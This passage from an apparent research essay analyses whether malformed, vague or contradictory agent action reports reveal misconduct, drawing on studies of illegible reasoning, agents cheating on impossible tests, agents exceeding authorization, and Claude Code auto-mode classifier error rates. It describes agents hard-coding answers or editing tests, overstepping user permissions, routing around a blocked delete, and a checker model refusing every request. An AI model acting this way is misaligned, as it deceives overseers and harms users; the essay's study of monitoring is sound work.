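An agent that declared "replace lines 40 to 52" would unintentionally give an incoherent report, like the agent that followed a junction into another folder. A declaration that identifies its target by content gives the harness a chance to detect a change in the target before any damage occurs.

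### A badly configured host

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, and two other models often filled their chains of thought with nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent answers. Jose discussed several possible explanations, including steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text) and more mundane ones, such as side effects of training. Illegible reasoning would be a serious warning sign if steganography were the cause.

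The main R1 test used 100 graduate-level science questions with the multiple-choice options removed, and R1 answered each question three times. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. The R1 requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models, and all of them went to a host called Targon.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code and a different host, Novita. These are the results, with the Targon column recalculated from Jose's data:

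| Result | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper reported a higher share of chains at the worst level, 29.4 percent. Nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the shared data, but the gibberish had disappeared whichever figure is correct.

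A fault in Targon's hosting is by far the most likely explanation for the strange text. If the text had been an efficient private notation, R1 should have done at least as well on Targon as on Novita. It did worse, and the gap was widest where the text was least legible. On questions where Targon's chains had an average legibility score of 7 or more, R1 was wrong 78 percent of the time on Targon and 48 percent on Novita. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so that doesn't explain the difference. Nobody has identified what Targon did differently, and DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so there is no official version to compare.

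A third host, Azure, caused a different failure. The first attempt at the rerun sent some requests there, and many of the responses had no final answer, so an overseer would have seen a missing report. The model had apparently reached a length limit while it was still reasoning.

Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose added that the right approach would have been to compare the model's abilities on different hosts first, and that GPT-4o had marked some reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow.

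Some of the paper's findings still hold. The rerun covered only R1, and Jose thinks, without much confidence, that the results for another model, QwQ, depend less on the host. The paper also found that cutting off the reasoning once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53 percent, which suggests that the illegible text was of some use to the models. The rerun is compatible with this, because garbled reasoning could be better than none and still worse than clear reasoning. The claims that illegibility grows with model size and question difficulty are less certain until someone repeats those tests on hosts known to work properly.

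Illegible reasoning is not always caused by how a model is hosted. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that researchers have observed it in OpenAI's models, but describes trouble reproducing it in open ones. It also reports that different grading models gave inconsistent scores and may have marked down Chinese passages that made sense in context.

The easiest test for an overseer is to send the same tasks to a second host. If the reports become clear and the answers improve, the agent did not cause the problem.

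### Errors in the wrong column

Even when every component works, someone can misread the log. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) collected 93,695 cases in which a model extracted information from a web page and entered it into a schema. For comparison, they ran GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 2,761 similar tasks, using a mode in which the provider turns the schema into a grammar for the model's output. If the provider refused a request, their script retried it in a looser mode.

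The script had to do this for 1,704 of the 2,760 tasks that Claude completed, or 62 percent. In 1,459 of those cases, the provider refused the request because of a rate limit. It allowed 20 new grammars per minute, and the script was sending 16 requests at once. The other 245 were real rejections, mostly because a schema was too large or used a feature the provider didn't support. An earlier report of the run mistakenly presented the 62 percent as the rate at which the provider rejected schemas. None of the refusals concerned anything Claude had written.

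Claude complied with the schema on 38.2 percent of the tasks if every refusal counts as a failure, but on 98.3 percent if compliance is judged by the output it eventually produced. When a harness logs rate limits, rejected schemas and malformed output under one error code, the log doesn't show which of them occurred.

About 3.5 percent of the outputs in the main dataset broke their schemas, for a similar mixture of reasons. Some came from models that stopped early or refused. In other cases, the web page had returned an error message or a CAPTCHA, so the model had little to extract.

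### How often models get the format wrong

None of this research gives a malformed-call rate for the strongest current models. The closest figures are from Brach and colleagues, whose results imply that GPT-5.6 broke the schema on 1.2 percent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.7 percent. Those tasks involved filling in forms, not calling tools, and neither model is its developer's newest.

The failure rate also rises with the complexity of the form. GPT-5.6 gave invalid outputs for 0.4 percent of the simplest schemas and 15.6 percent of the most complex, although there were only 32 of the most complex schemas and Claude got them all right. In the main dataset, where most outputs came from the older GPT-4o-mini, the share of valid outputs fell from 98 percent to 20 percent once the fields were nested seven or more levels deep. The eleven fields in Sato's declaration are far simpler than that,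 so a capable model should have a failure rate near the low end of these ranges.

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison for smaller models. They gave six models 285 tasks with written manuals to follow, such as an airline's cabin safety procedures, and ran each task five times. They counted a run as a crash if it left no readable record of tool calls.

| Model | Crash rate |
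|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20.9B | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 36B | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 8.2B | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1% |
| Gemma4 8.0B | 0.0% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-OSS crashed on 23.4 percent of its runs in the office purchasing and travel domain. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never crashed, but 21 percent of its failures on the cabin safety tasks were prose replies with no tool call. Anand and colleagues suspect that the very long manual made it passive. As the R1 case shows, a crash rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the model or the software running it caused the crashes.

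How often a model crashed had little to do with how well it followed the manual. Qwen3.6 had the second-highest crash rate but followed the manuals best overall. Gemma4 never crashed, and almost all of its failures came from changing data before making the lookups the manual required. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can behave well without producing tidy output, and vice versa.

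The models also often skipped required steps. Of the 10,895 checks they failed, 58 percent failed because the model never made a call the manual required, usually a lookup. Only 2 percent failed because the model made the right calls in the wrong order. A declaration is another required step, so it is unsurprising that Wang and colleagues' cooperative model left it out in about half of the relevant runs.

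A well-formed report can be wrong for equally ordinary reasons. Brach and colleagues checked 100 outputs from GPT-5-nano by hand. Every output followed its schema, but the reviewers changed 272 of the 858 values. Some of these corrections only replaced a paraphrase with the exact wording from the page, but the small model still filled many fields with false statements, though it had no motive to mislead.

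### A reader who can't follow

The reader of a report is often another model, usually a cheaper and weaker one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They took chains that led to correct answers, showed a weak model progressively longer portions of each, and measured how often it reached the answer from there. A chain that skips steps helps the weak model less, so it scores lower.

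GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th in how useful its reasoning was to weaker models. Its reasoning was short and efficient, and it left out steps a weaker model needed. More accurate models tended to score somewhat lower on usefulness, but there were exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which wrote much longer chains of reasoning, ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness.

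Roytburg and colleagues then had weak models judge whether chains of thought were correct, including some with planted errors. On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, one weak model caught a fairly similar share of the errors whichever model had written the reasoning. But the share of its flags that were justified varied by 80 percentage points between the best and worst cases. When the reasoning was hard to follow, it mostly erred by flagging sound work. On mathematics problems too, a higher share of flags were justified when the reasoning was more useful to weak models. Models that were being unclear on purpose could also produce this pattern, but nothing in the tests gave them a reason to try.

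Replacing one weak reader with another barely changed the ranking of the 12 models, so the differences between models don't just reflect one reader's quirks. On graduate-level science questions, however, the link between usefulness and justified flags disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. They attribute this to missing knowledge, because a weak reader can recheck arithmetic but can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned.

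The study covered only open models and had no human readers. But its results suggest that when a weak monitor finds a report unclear, it is sensible to next show the same report to a more capable reader, before asking about the agent's motives.

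## Do agents that misbehave give worse reports?

Agents doing harmless work produce many failed reports, so a failed report is evidence of misconduct only if misbehaving agents produce them more often. Two papers from November 2026 come closest to testing this. Bobadilla and colleagues gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and Wang and colleagues gave agents ambiguous requests that made it easy to do too much. In both experiments, agents often described the bad action clearly before taking it.

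### Cheating on impossible tests

These are the seven types that an agent can declare for a shell command in EPISTEME, the harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built:

| Type | Meaning | Read-only? |
|---|---|---|
| collect-info | Look at something | Yes |
| test-hypothesis | Run an experiment to confirm or refute a belief | Yes |
| verify | Rerun a known check on finished work | Yes |
| setup | Prepare the environment | No |
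| change-state | Make a lasting change that is part of the task | No |
| revert | Undo an earlier change that proved wrong | No |
| cleanup | Remove temporary files the agent created | No |

The harness rejects a command if the type is missing or not on the list, or if the stated reason is shorter than 20 characters, and the agent must resubmit. Otherwise, the harness runs the command in an isolated workspace without internet access and compares the files before and after.

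The harness records a contradiction if the changes prove the declared type false, for example when a "verify" command changes a file or a "cleanup" deletes a file the agent didn't create. A command declared read-only that contains "rm", which deletes files, gets only a warning, because the file might not exist and then nothing would change. The harness separately flags any change to a protected file, such as a test, whatever type the agent declared.

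The tasks came from the benchmark ImpossibleBench. In each task, the agent must write a function that fits a description and passes a set of tests, but one test requires an answer that contradicts the description, or two tests require different answers for the same input. The right response is to report the faulty test. An agent can cheat by editing the test or by tailoring its code to the test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

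Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, each attempted 206 tasks. Of the 400 runs that finished, 49 involved cheating. The agent edited the tests in 16 of those runs and tailored its code in 33. The harness recorded its findings without acting on them, so they didn't affect what the agents did.

| What the records showed | Cheating runs, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| The agent's own reasons disclosed the cheat | 44 |
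| The checker contradicted a declared type | 3, all among the 44 |
| Neither | 5 |

One agent, for instance, declared that it would insert "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". Two people judged whether the reasons disclosed the cheat. They agreed on 46 of the 49 runs, then discussed the other three.

In three of the five remaining runs, the agent edited a test but gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." A check for vagueness would probably pass that claim because it is specific. In the other two runs, the agent changed its code and gave a general reason.

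The disclosure rate of 90 percent is probably higher than an ordinary reviewer would find. The two judges looked at commands and edits that the researchers had already identified as the cheat, whereas a reviewer would have to find them among the 6,998 calls in the 400 runs. The agents also had little reason to be secretive, since they were told to make the tests pass and may not have regarded a hard-coded answer as something to hide. An agent that expected a penalty might write differently, and training can change what agents disclose.

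### Why the checker contradicted so few cheats

In the three contradicted runs, the agent edited the test file with a shell command that it had declared as read-only or as a revert. The checker could not catch any of the 33 runs with tailored code this way, because the agents made all of those changes with a file-editing tool. EPISTEME labels every such edit "change-state" itself, so the agent makes no claim that the effects could contradict. Most edits were of this kind, with 1,989 calls to file-editing tools compared with 98 shell commands that the agents declared as "change-state".

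Bobadilla and colleagues note that requiring a type for file edits would extend the check to them. But this would do little to catch tailored code. An agent that hard-codes an answer has made a lasting change as part of the task, so "change-state" would be a true description of the edit, just as it would be for an honest fix.

The flag on protected files is better suited to catching edited tests because it doesn't depend on what the agent declares. But innocent edits can also trigger it. In four of the 49 cheating runs, the benchmark's own test file was too broken to run, so the agent may have been repairing it.

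The three contradictions don't look much like attempts at concealment either, because in each of those runs the agent also stated the cheat in its reasons. If an agent labels a command as read-only but explains that it is changing a test, it more likely chose a poor label than tried to hide the change.

### The missing comparison

Contradictions appeared in 3 of the 49 cheating runs, or 6.1 percent. A likelihood ratio also requires the rate in honest runs. Bobadilla and colleagues don't report that rate or how many declarations the harness rejected in either group. They have published the raw runs, so someone could count both.

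Until then, the ratio could be almost anything. Here is what it would be for four invented counts among the 351 runs without cheating:

| Honest runs with a contradiction | Share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 10.7 |
| 7 | 2.0% | 3.1 |
| 21 | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| 42 | 12.0% | 0.5 |

Honest runs could produce contradictions. For example, Python often saves compiled copies of the files it runs, so an honest "verify" command could change the workspace. Whether that counts as a contradiction depends on which files the checker ignores.

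Anyone doing the count would also need to choose the comparison group carefully. Every contradiction requires a change to a file, and Qwen changed no files in 72 of its 197 runs. Including those runs would make contradictions look rarer in honest work than they are when honest agents edit files. Run length matters too, because each command is another chance to choose the wrong label. Qwen's median run had eight tool calls and its longest had 144. If cheating runs tend to be longer, they will contain more contradictions for that reason alone.

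The 6.1 percent is itself very uncertain. With only three cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 percent.

### Clear reports of the wrong action

Wang and colleagues studied a milder misbehavior, where an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. They took 96 requests from AmPermBench, a benchmark of ambiguous instructions for canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up storage. Some requests identify an object exactly. Others only describe it, such as the user's "stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers, and the agent has to work out which jobs those are.

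GPT-6.1 Terra, a strong model, did the planning. In three of the six arrangements, a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, decided what could go ahead. The researchers trusted the smaller model to try to follow the user, but not to always be right.

| Arrangement | How it works | Unauthorized action, out of 96 | Unfinished work, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | It has the tools and nobody checks it | 15 | 77 |
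| Small model alone | The same, with the smaller model | 1 | 92 |
| Declaration only | The strong model must announce each change, but nobody reads the announcements | 10 | 82 |
| Blind review | The small model sees the user's words and the planner's command, and approves or declines | 10 | 76 |
| Intent-visible review | The small model also sees the planner's stated goal and a quotation from the user, which software checks | 2 | 87 |
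| Intent contract | The planner has no tools. It submits a goal, a quotation and limits, and the small model writes the command | 10 | 76 |

A run can appear in both columns, and an agent that stopped to ask a question usually counted as unfinished.

Showing the reviewer the planner's goal seems to help a lot here, since unauthorized actions fell from 10 to 2. But part of the difference is that much less happened. Intent-visible review changed something in only nine runs, compared with 20 under blind review and 22 under contracts. Many agents had stopped because the requests used a term that didn't appear anywhere in the environment. When the researchers added a sentence explaining the term, agents acted more often and the advantage mostly disappeared:

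| Arrangement, with the term explained | Runs that changed something | Runs with an unauthorized change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| Blind review | 58 | 25 | 43% |
| Intent-visible review | 37 | 18 | 49% |
| Intent contract | 64 | 29 | 45% |

All of these errors occurred on requests that covered a range of tickets. The planner had picked the wrong objects, and the small model couldn't check its choices because it couldn't see the environment.

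The contracts were clear. On the original requests, ten contract runs changed a wrong object, and in all ten the planner had named that object in the contract. The same was true of all 29 such runs after the researchers explained the term. The planner had misread the request and accurately reported its misreading. These contracts would have passed both a vagueness check and a comparison with the command.

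The researchers also told the small model to decline if it couldn't tell whether the user had asked for this change to these objects. Unauthorized actions went from 29 to 30. A contract that named particular jobs and correctly quoted the user gave the model little reason for doubt.

This perfect record is partly due to the design. The small model could act only on objects that the planner named, so a vague contract would usually have led to no change. The result shows that a clear report can accompany a wrong action, but not how a planner would write if it could act without naming its targets, or if it were deceptive. Wang and colleagues tested one pair of cooperative models, and their 96 requests came from only 16 templates.

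### What human liars leave out

No agent in either experiment was told to hide anything, so the experiments don't allow the comparison that psychologists who study lying can make by asking some participants to lie and others to tell the truth.

Single features of a person's language are poor signs of lying. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reviews a meta-analysis that found no link between lying and the use of "I" or "we", negative emotional words, or a varied vocabulary. Combining several features works better. One method, Criteria-Based Content Analysis, scores a statement on 19 features that researchers expect to be more common in true accounts. Across 39 studies of adults, truth tellers scored higher than liars by 0.55 standard deviations on average.

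Some of those 19 features, such as telling events out of order and correcting oneself without prompting, count as signs of truthfulness but would look like faults in an action declaration. Liars tend to avoid correcting themselves because they think it sounds suspicious. The effect is small, but it is a reason to doubt that a messy statement signals dishonesty.

The closest parallel to a vague report comes from the verifiability approach, which counts the details in a statement that an investigator could check, on the theory that liars avoid giving them. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. Uncheckable details did not distinguish the two groups. Another meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements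 using the verifiability approach* (2021), put the difference in checkable details at 0.49 standard deviations. The difference was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, which is a concern for practical use. Both papers call for more replications.

A difference of 0.42 standard deviations is a weak basis for suspecting any one person. Suppose the number of checkable details follows a bell curve with the same spread for liars and truth tellers, and an investigator flags everyone below the midpoint between the two averages. The investigator would flag about 58 percent of liars and 42 percent of truth tellers, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A lower cutoff would give a higher ratio but miss more liars.

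Agents could also have an incentive to avoid checkable details. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, participants carried out a mission, and some were told to lie about why they had done it. The interviewers asked only what the participants had done, so the liars could have answered truthfully and in full, but they still gave fewer details than the truthful participants. An agent that deletes the right logs for a hidden reason would be in a similar position.

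The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to agents. People who lie may struggle to invent details, or may keep the story simple on purpose, but a language model can easily write plausible details. The human studies also let people choose how much to say, while a declaration has fixed fields. If the target must be the path of an existing folder, an agent can't get its command approved by leaving the path out. And an agent that has misread a request isn't lying, so there is no reason to expect its report to resemble a liar's.

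### The evidence for each kind of failed report

For missing reports, there is one small comparison, and it points the opposite way from what an overseer might expect. It comes from the declaration-only arrangement, where the INTENT heading appeared in 14 of the 30 runs that changed something. Wang and colleagues found it in 8 of the 10 runs with an unauthorized action. If those ten runs are all among the 30, as the definition of an unauthorized action implies, subtraction gives the rest:

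| Runs that changed something | Heading present | Heading missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an unauthorized action | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Without one | 6 | 14 | 70% |

The likelihood ratio for a missing heading is 20 / 70, or about 0.3, so in this sample a missing declaration was a sign of acceptable conduct. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a probability of about 2 percent that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. That overstates the evidence, because the test assumes independent runs and many of these requests shared a template. The text search was also crude, because it counted a declaration as present if it found one heading, even if the agent then made five other changes unannounced.

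A fairly ordinary explanation for the pattern is that all ten unauthorized actions came from requests covering a range of tickets, where the agent may have had more changes to make and so more occasions to write the heading. Thirty runs are too few to treat missing declarations as reassuring, but nothing here supports treating them as a sign of misconduct either. In a harness that enforces the rule, such as EPISTEME, the useful figure would be how often each group of agents tried to run undeclared commands.

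There is even less evidence on malformed reports. Neither paper compares how often they occur in good and bad runs. Wang and colleagues report that in 54 contract runs on a separate set of small file-editing tasks, software rejected three goals because they contained a command line, which the goal format forbids. None of the 54 runs ended with an unauthorized change. Three rejections are far too few for an estimate, but they fit the harmless causes of format errors better than misconduct.

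In theory, vague reports are the most suspicious kind, because vagueness can conceal something and a broken format usually can't. The direct evidence is poor. Only two of the 49 cheating runs in EPISTEME combined a changed program with a general reason, and nobody rated the reasons in the honest runs. In the intent experiments, vagueness depended mainly on the arrangement. The planner's contracts named all 56 objects that were changed as a result. Under blind review, the same model's goals named only 4 of 54, while its commands named 39. The contract rules required the planner to name exact objects, and there was no accompanying command to supply what the goal left out. An overseer who compared goals across the two arrangements would mostly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

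Incoherent reports are the hardest to judge as a group because the value of a contradiction as evidence depends on what the report contradicts. A mismatch between a declared type and a file change has an unknown likelihood ratio, for the reasons above. A mismatch with the user's actual request is better evidence about whether the action is authorized. In the file-editing tasks, Wang and colleagues secretly added a harmless extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The software had the original message and rejected all 72 contracts and review requests that quoted the added sentence. Each rejection identified work the user had not asked for, even though the planner had quoted its copy correctly.

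## How many alarms would be false, and what would they cost?

Suppose an overseer did find a kind of failed report with a high likelihood ratio. Most of the alarms could still be false, because harmless actions vastly outnumber bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. In odds form, it is:

odds of misconduct given the sign = odds of misconduct beforehand × likelihood ratio

If one action in 10,000 is misconduct, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9,999. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9,999, or 1 to 3,333.

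### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents take a million actions, 100 of which are misconduct. The company could raise an alarm when a report is malformed, when it is still malformed after several retries, or when it contradicts the effects observed afterwards.

| Sign | Rate in harmless actions | Rate in bad actions | Likelihood ratio | Harmless actions flagged | Bad actions flagged | Share of flags that are bad |
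|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed report | 2% | 6% | 3 | 19,998 | 6 | 0.03% |
| Still failing after retries | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Contradicts observed effects | 0.001% | 6% | 6,000 | 10 | 6 | 38% |

The first sign, a malformed report, and the third, a contradiction, catch the same six bad actions. They differ only in how often they flag harmless actions, which are 2,000 times less likely to show a contradiction than a malformed report. Catching more bad actions would hardly help the first sign. Even if all 100 bad actions came with malformed reports, only about 0.5 percent of the flagged actions would be bad.

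The second result depends on retries fixing nearly every harmless fault. For the rate to fall from 2 percent to 0.01 percent, only one harmless malformed report in 200 can keep failing. That is optimistic for some models, since those Zhu and Wang tested repaired only 19 of 32 broken explanations. If one in ten kept failing, about 2,000 harmless reports would be flagged for the single bad one.

The third result depends on a very accurate checker. Its 6 percent detection rate is close to the share of cheating runs in which EPISTEME found a contradiction, but nobody has measured how often contradictions appear in harmless actions. Junctions and database triggers can cause them. If they appeared in one harmless action in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, the share of flagged actions that are bad would fall from 38 percent to 0.6 percent.

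All three results also depend on the base rate. If 1,000 of the million actions were bad instead of 100, the shares would be 0.3, 9 and 86 percent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research lab Transluce, gives a rough idea of the real rate. In the public part of the data, 1.9 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and 1.8 percent a severe case of overstating success. If a session has 100 actions and each bad session has one bad action, 1.9 percent of sessions is 190 bad actions in a million. The invented figure of 100 is therefore plausible for coding work, but almost half of the severe review cases came from one user's sessions, so the rate probably varies a lot between workplaces.

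At one minute per flag, a person would need 333 hours to review the malformed reports and 16 minutes to review the contradictions. But a company with a short queue can still be unsafe, because flagging contradictions misses 94 of the 100 bad actions and flagging repeated failures misses 99.

### Why test results look better

Researchers usually test detectors on data with far more misconduct than a company would see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets in the eleven evaluations they examined. One detector they trained ranked a random attack above a random harmless session about 88 percent of the time, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2 percent of sessions contained attacks.

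The kind of harmless work also affects how many alerts are correct. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, between 3.9 and 11.7 percent of alerts were correct.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports results for a detector of failed agent runs. In the test data, 144 of 165 runs were failures, and at least 97 percent of the detector's flags were correct. If only 1 percent of runs failed, about 6 percent of the flags would be correct. The paper recommends setting the threshold for flagging a run according to how many alerts a team can handle.

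### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for an alarm system in daily use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software first removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The figures therefore show the consequences of false positives, but not how useful self-reports are.

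Read-only actions and most file edits inside the project skip the classifier. For everything else, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second stage then reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates:

| Test set | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
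| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

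Of the invented million actions, the full system would block about 4,000 harmless ones and 83 bad ones. Only one block in 49 would be correct, even though the system wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250. With the first stage alone, about one block in 900 would be correct.

Anthropic can tolerate this because people rarely have to deal with a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false positive usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, both limits still apply and users can't change them.

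Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached a limit, because there was nobody to ask. Now it blocks the action and the agent keeps working, so in most such runs, reaching the limit neither stops the agent nor alerts anyone.

Repeated blocks are weak evidence of misconduct in this system. According to the documentation, the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the company's infrastructure. The same gap can cause repeated false positives, so three blocks in a row shouldn't count as three independent warnings.

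A count of denials doesn't show how many were justified. The payroll company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10 percent of its sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one denial, so Gusto's figure could arise without any dangerous actions.

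### How well people catch dangerous commands

Sending every alarm to a person would help only if people reviewed alarms carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Once per session, the software replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

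| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

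At the testers' average detection rate, a person who spent 333 hours reviewing all 20,004 malformed reports would catch, on average, fewer than one of the six bad actions. At the rate for long sessions, the expected number is 0.3.

Anthropic measured its own product and reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The testers were also not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. The results cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The catch rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which comes from different data.

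Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode. A Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article leaves auto mode whenever the work touches production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends reviewing such changes by hand. If many users do the same, the manual sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed them well.

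Security researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are safe. But they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests that this difference arises partly because most requests to approve a command show only the raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come more from tiredness and pressure to deliver than from trust in the agent.

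Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled what fatigue does to an alarm system. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20 percent:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

In the simulation, which used 125 mostly difficult agent actions, escalating more actions made the system less safe past a certain point. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to look at everything, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent of actions.

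This follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no people took part in the study. The curve seems too generous about the early part of a session, when Anthropic's testers already missed most of the dangerous commands.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, university researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases. They created AmPermBench, the benchmark from which Wang and colleagues took their ambiguous requests. The full set's 128 requests vary in how specific the wording is, how many objects it could cover and how risky the setting is. For each request, a fixed rule determines which objects the agent may change.

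The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorized ones, a miss rate of 81.0 percent, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized ones, or 19.8 percent. The classifier never received 93 of the changes because they were file edits inside the project, which partly explains the miss rate. When the usual command for deleting stored files wasn't available, the agent instead edited the file that listed those stored files.

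The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it did evaluate:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | 27 | 64 | 29.7% |
| Authorized | 22 | 47 | 31.9% |

The likelihood ratio of a block is 29.7 / 31.9, or about 0.9, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that the action was unauthorized. Just over half of the blocks were correct, but only because more than half of the actions were unauthorized. On Anthropic's own data, the ratio is about 83 / 0.4, or roughly 200.

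The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary work and misses on cases where an agent had overreached by accident, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects side by side. They also counted each retry of a blocked command separately, which raised the false-positive rate. A language model labeled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Still, an alarm that is strong evidence on one kind of work can be useless on another.

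A second independent test explains much of the gap. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, three coding agents that each have their own automatic checker.

| Checker | Unauthorized actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
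|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any earlier command. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that other people's files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which objects the agent could change and whose they had to be. When the checkers judged the same actions again, they missed 8 to 26 percent of the unauthorized ones and blocked only 2 or 3 percent of the authorized ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

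The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's instructions would be. But they reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold can't do. A company with many false alarms may benefit more from clearer instructions than from a stricter checker.

Yang and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the improvement was misleading. The new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as an alarm and blocks the action. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

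### Costs beyond the reviewer's time

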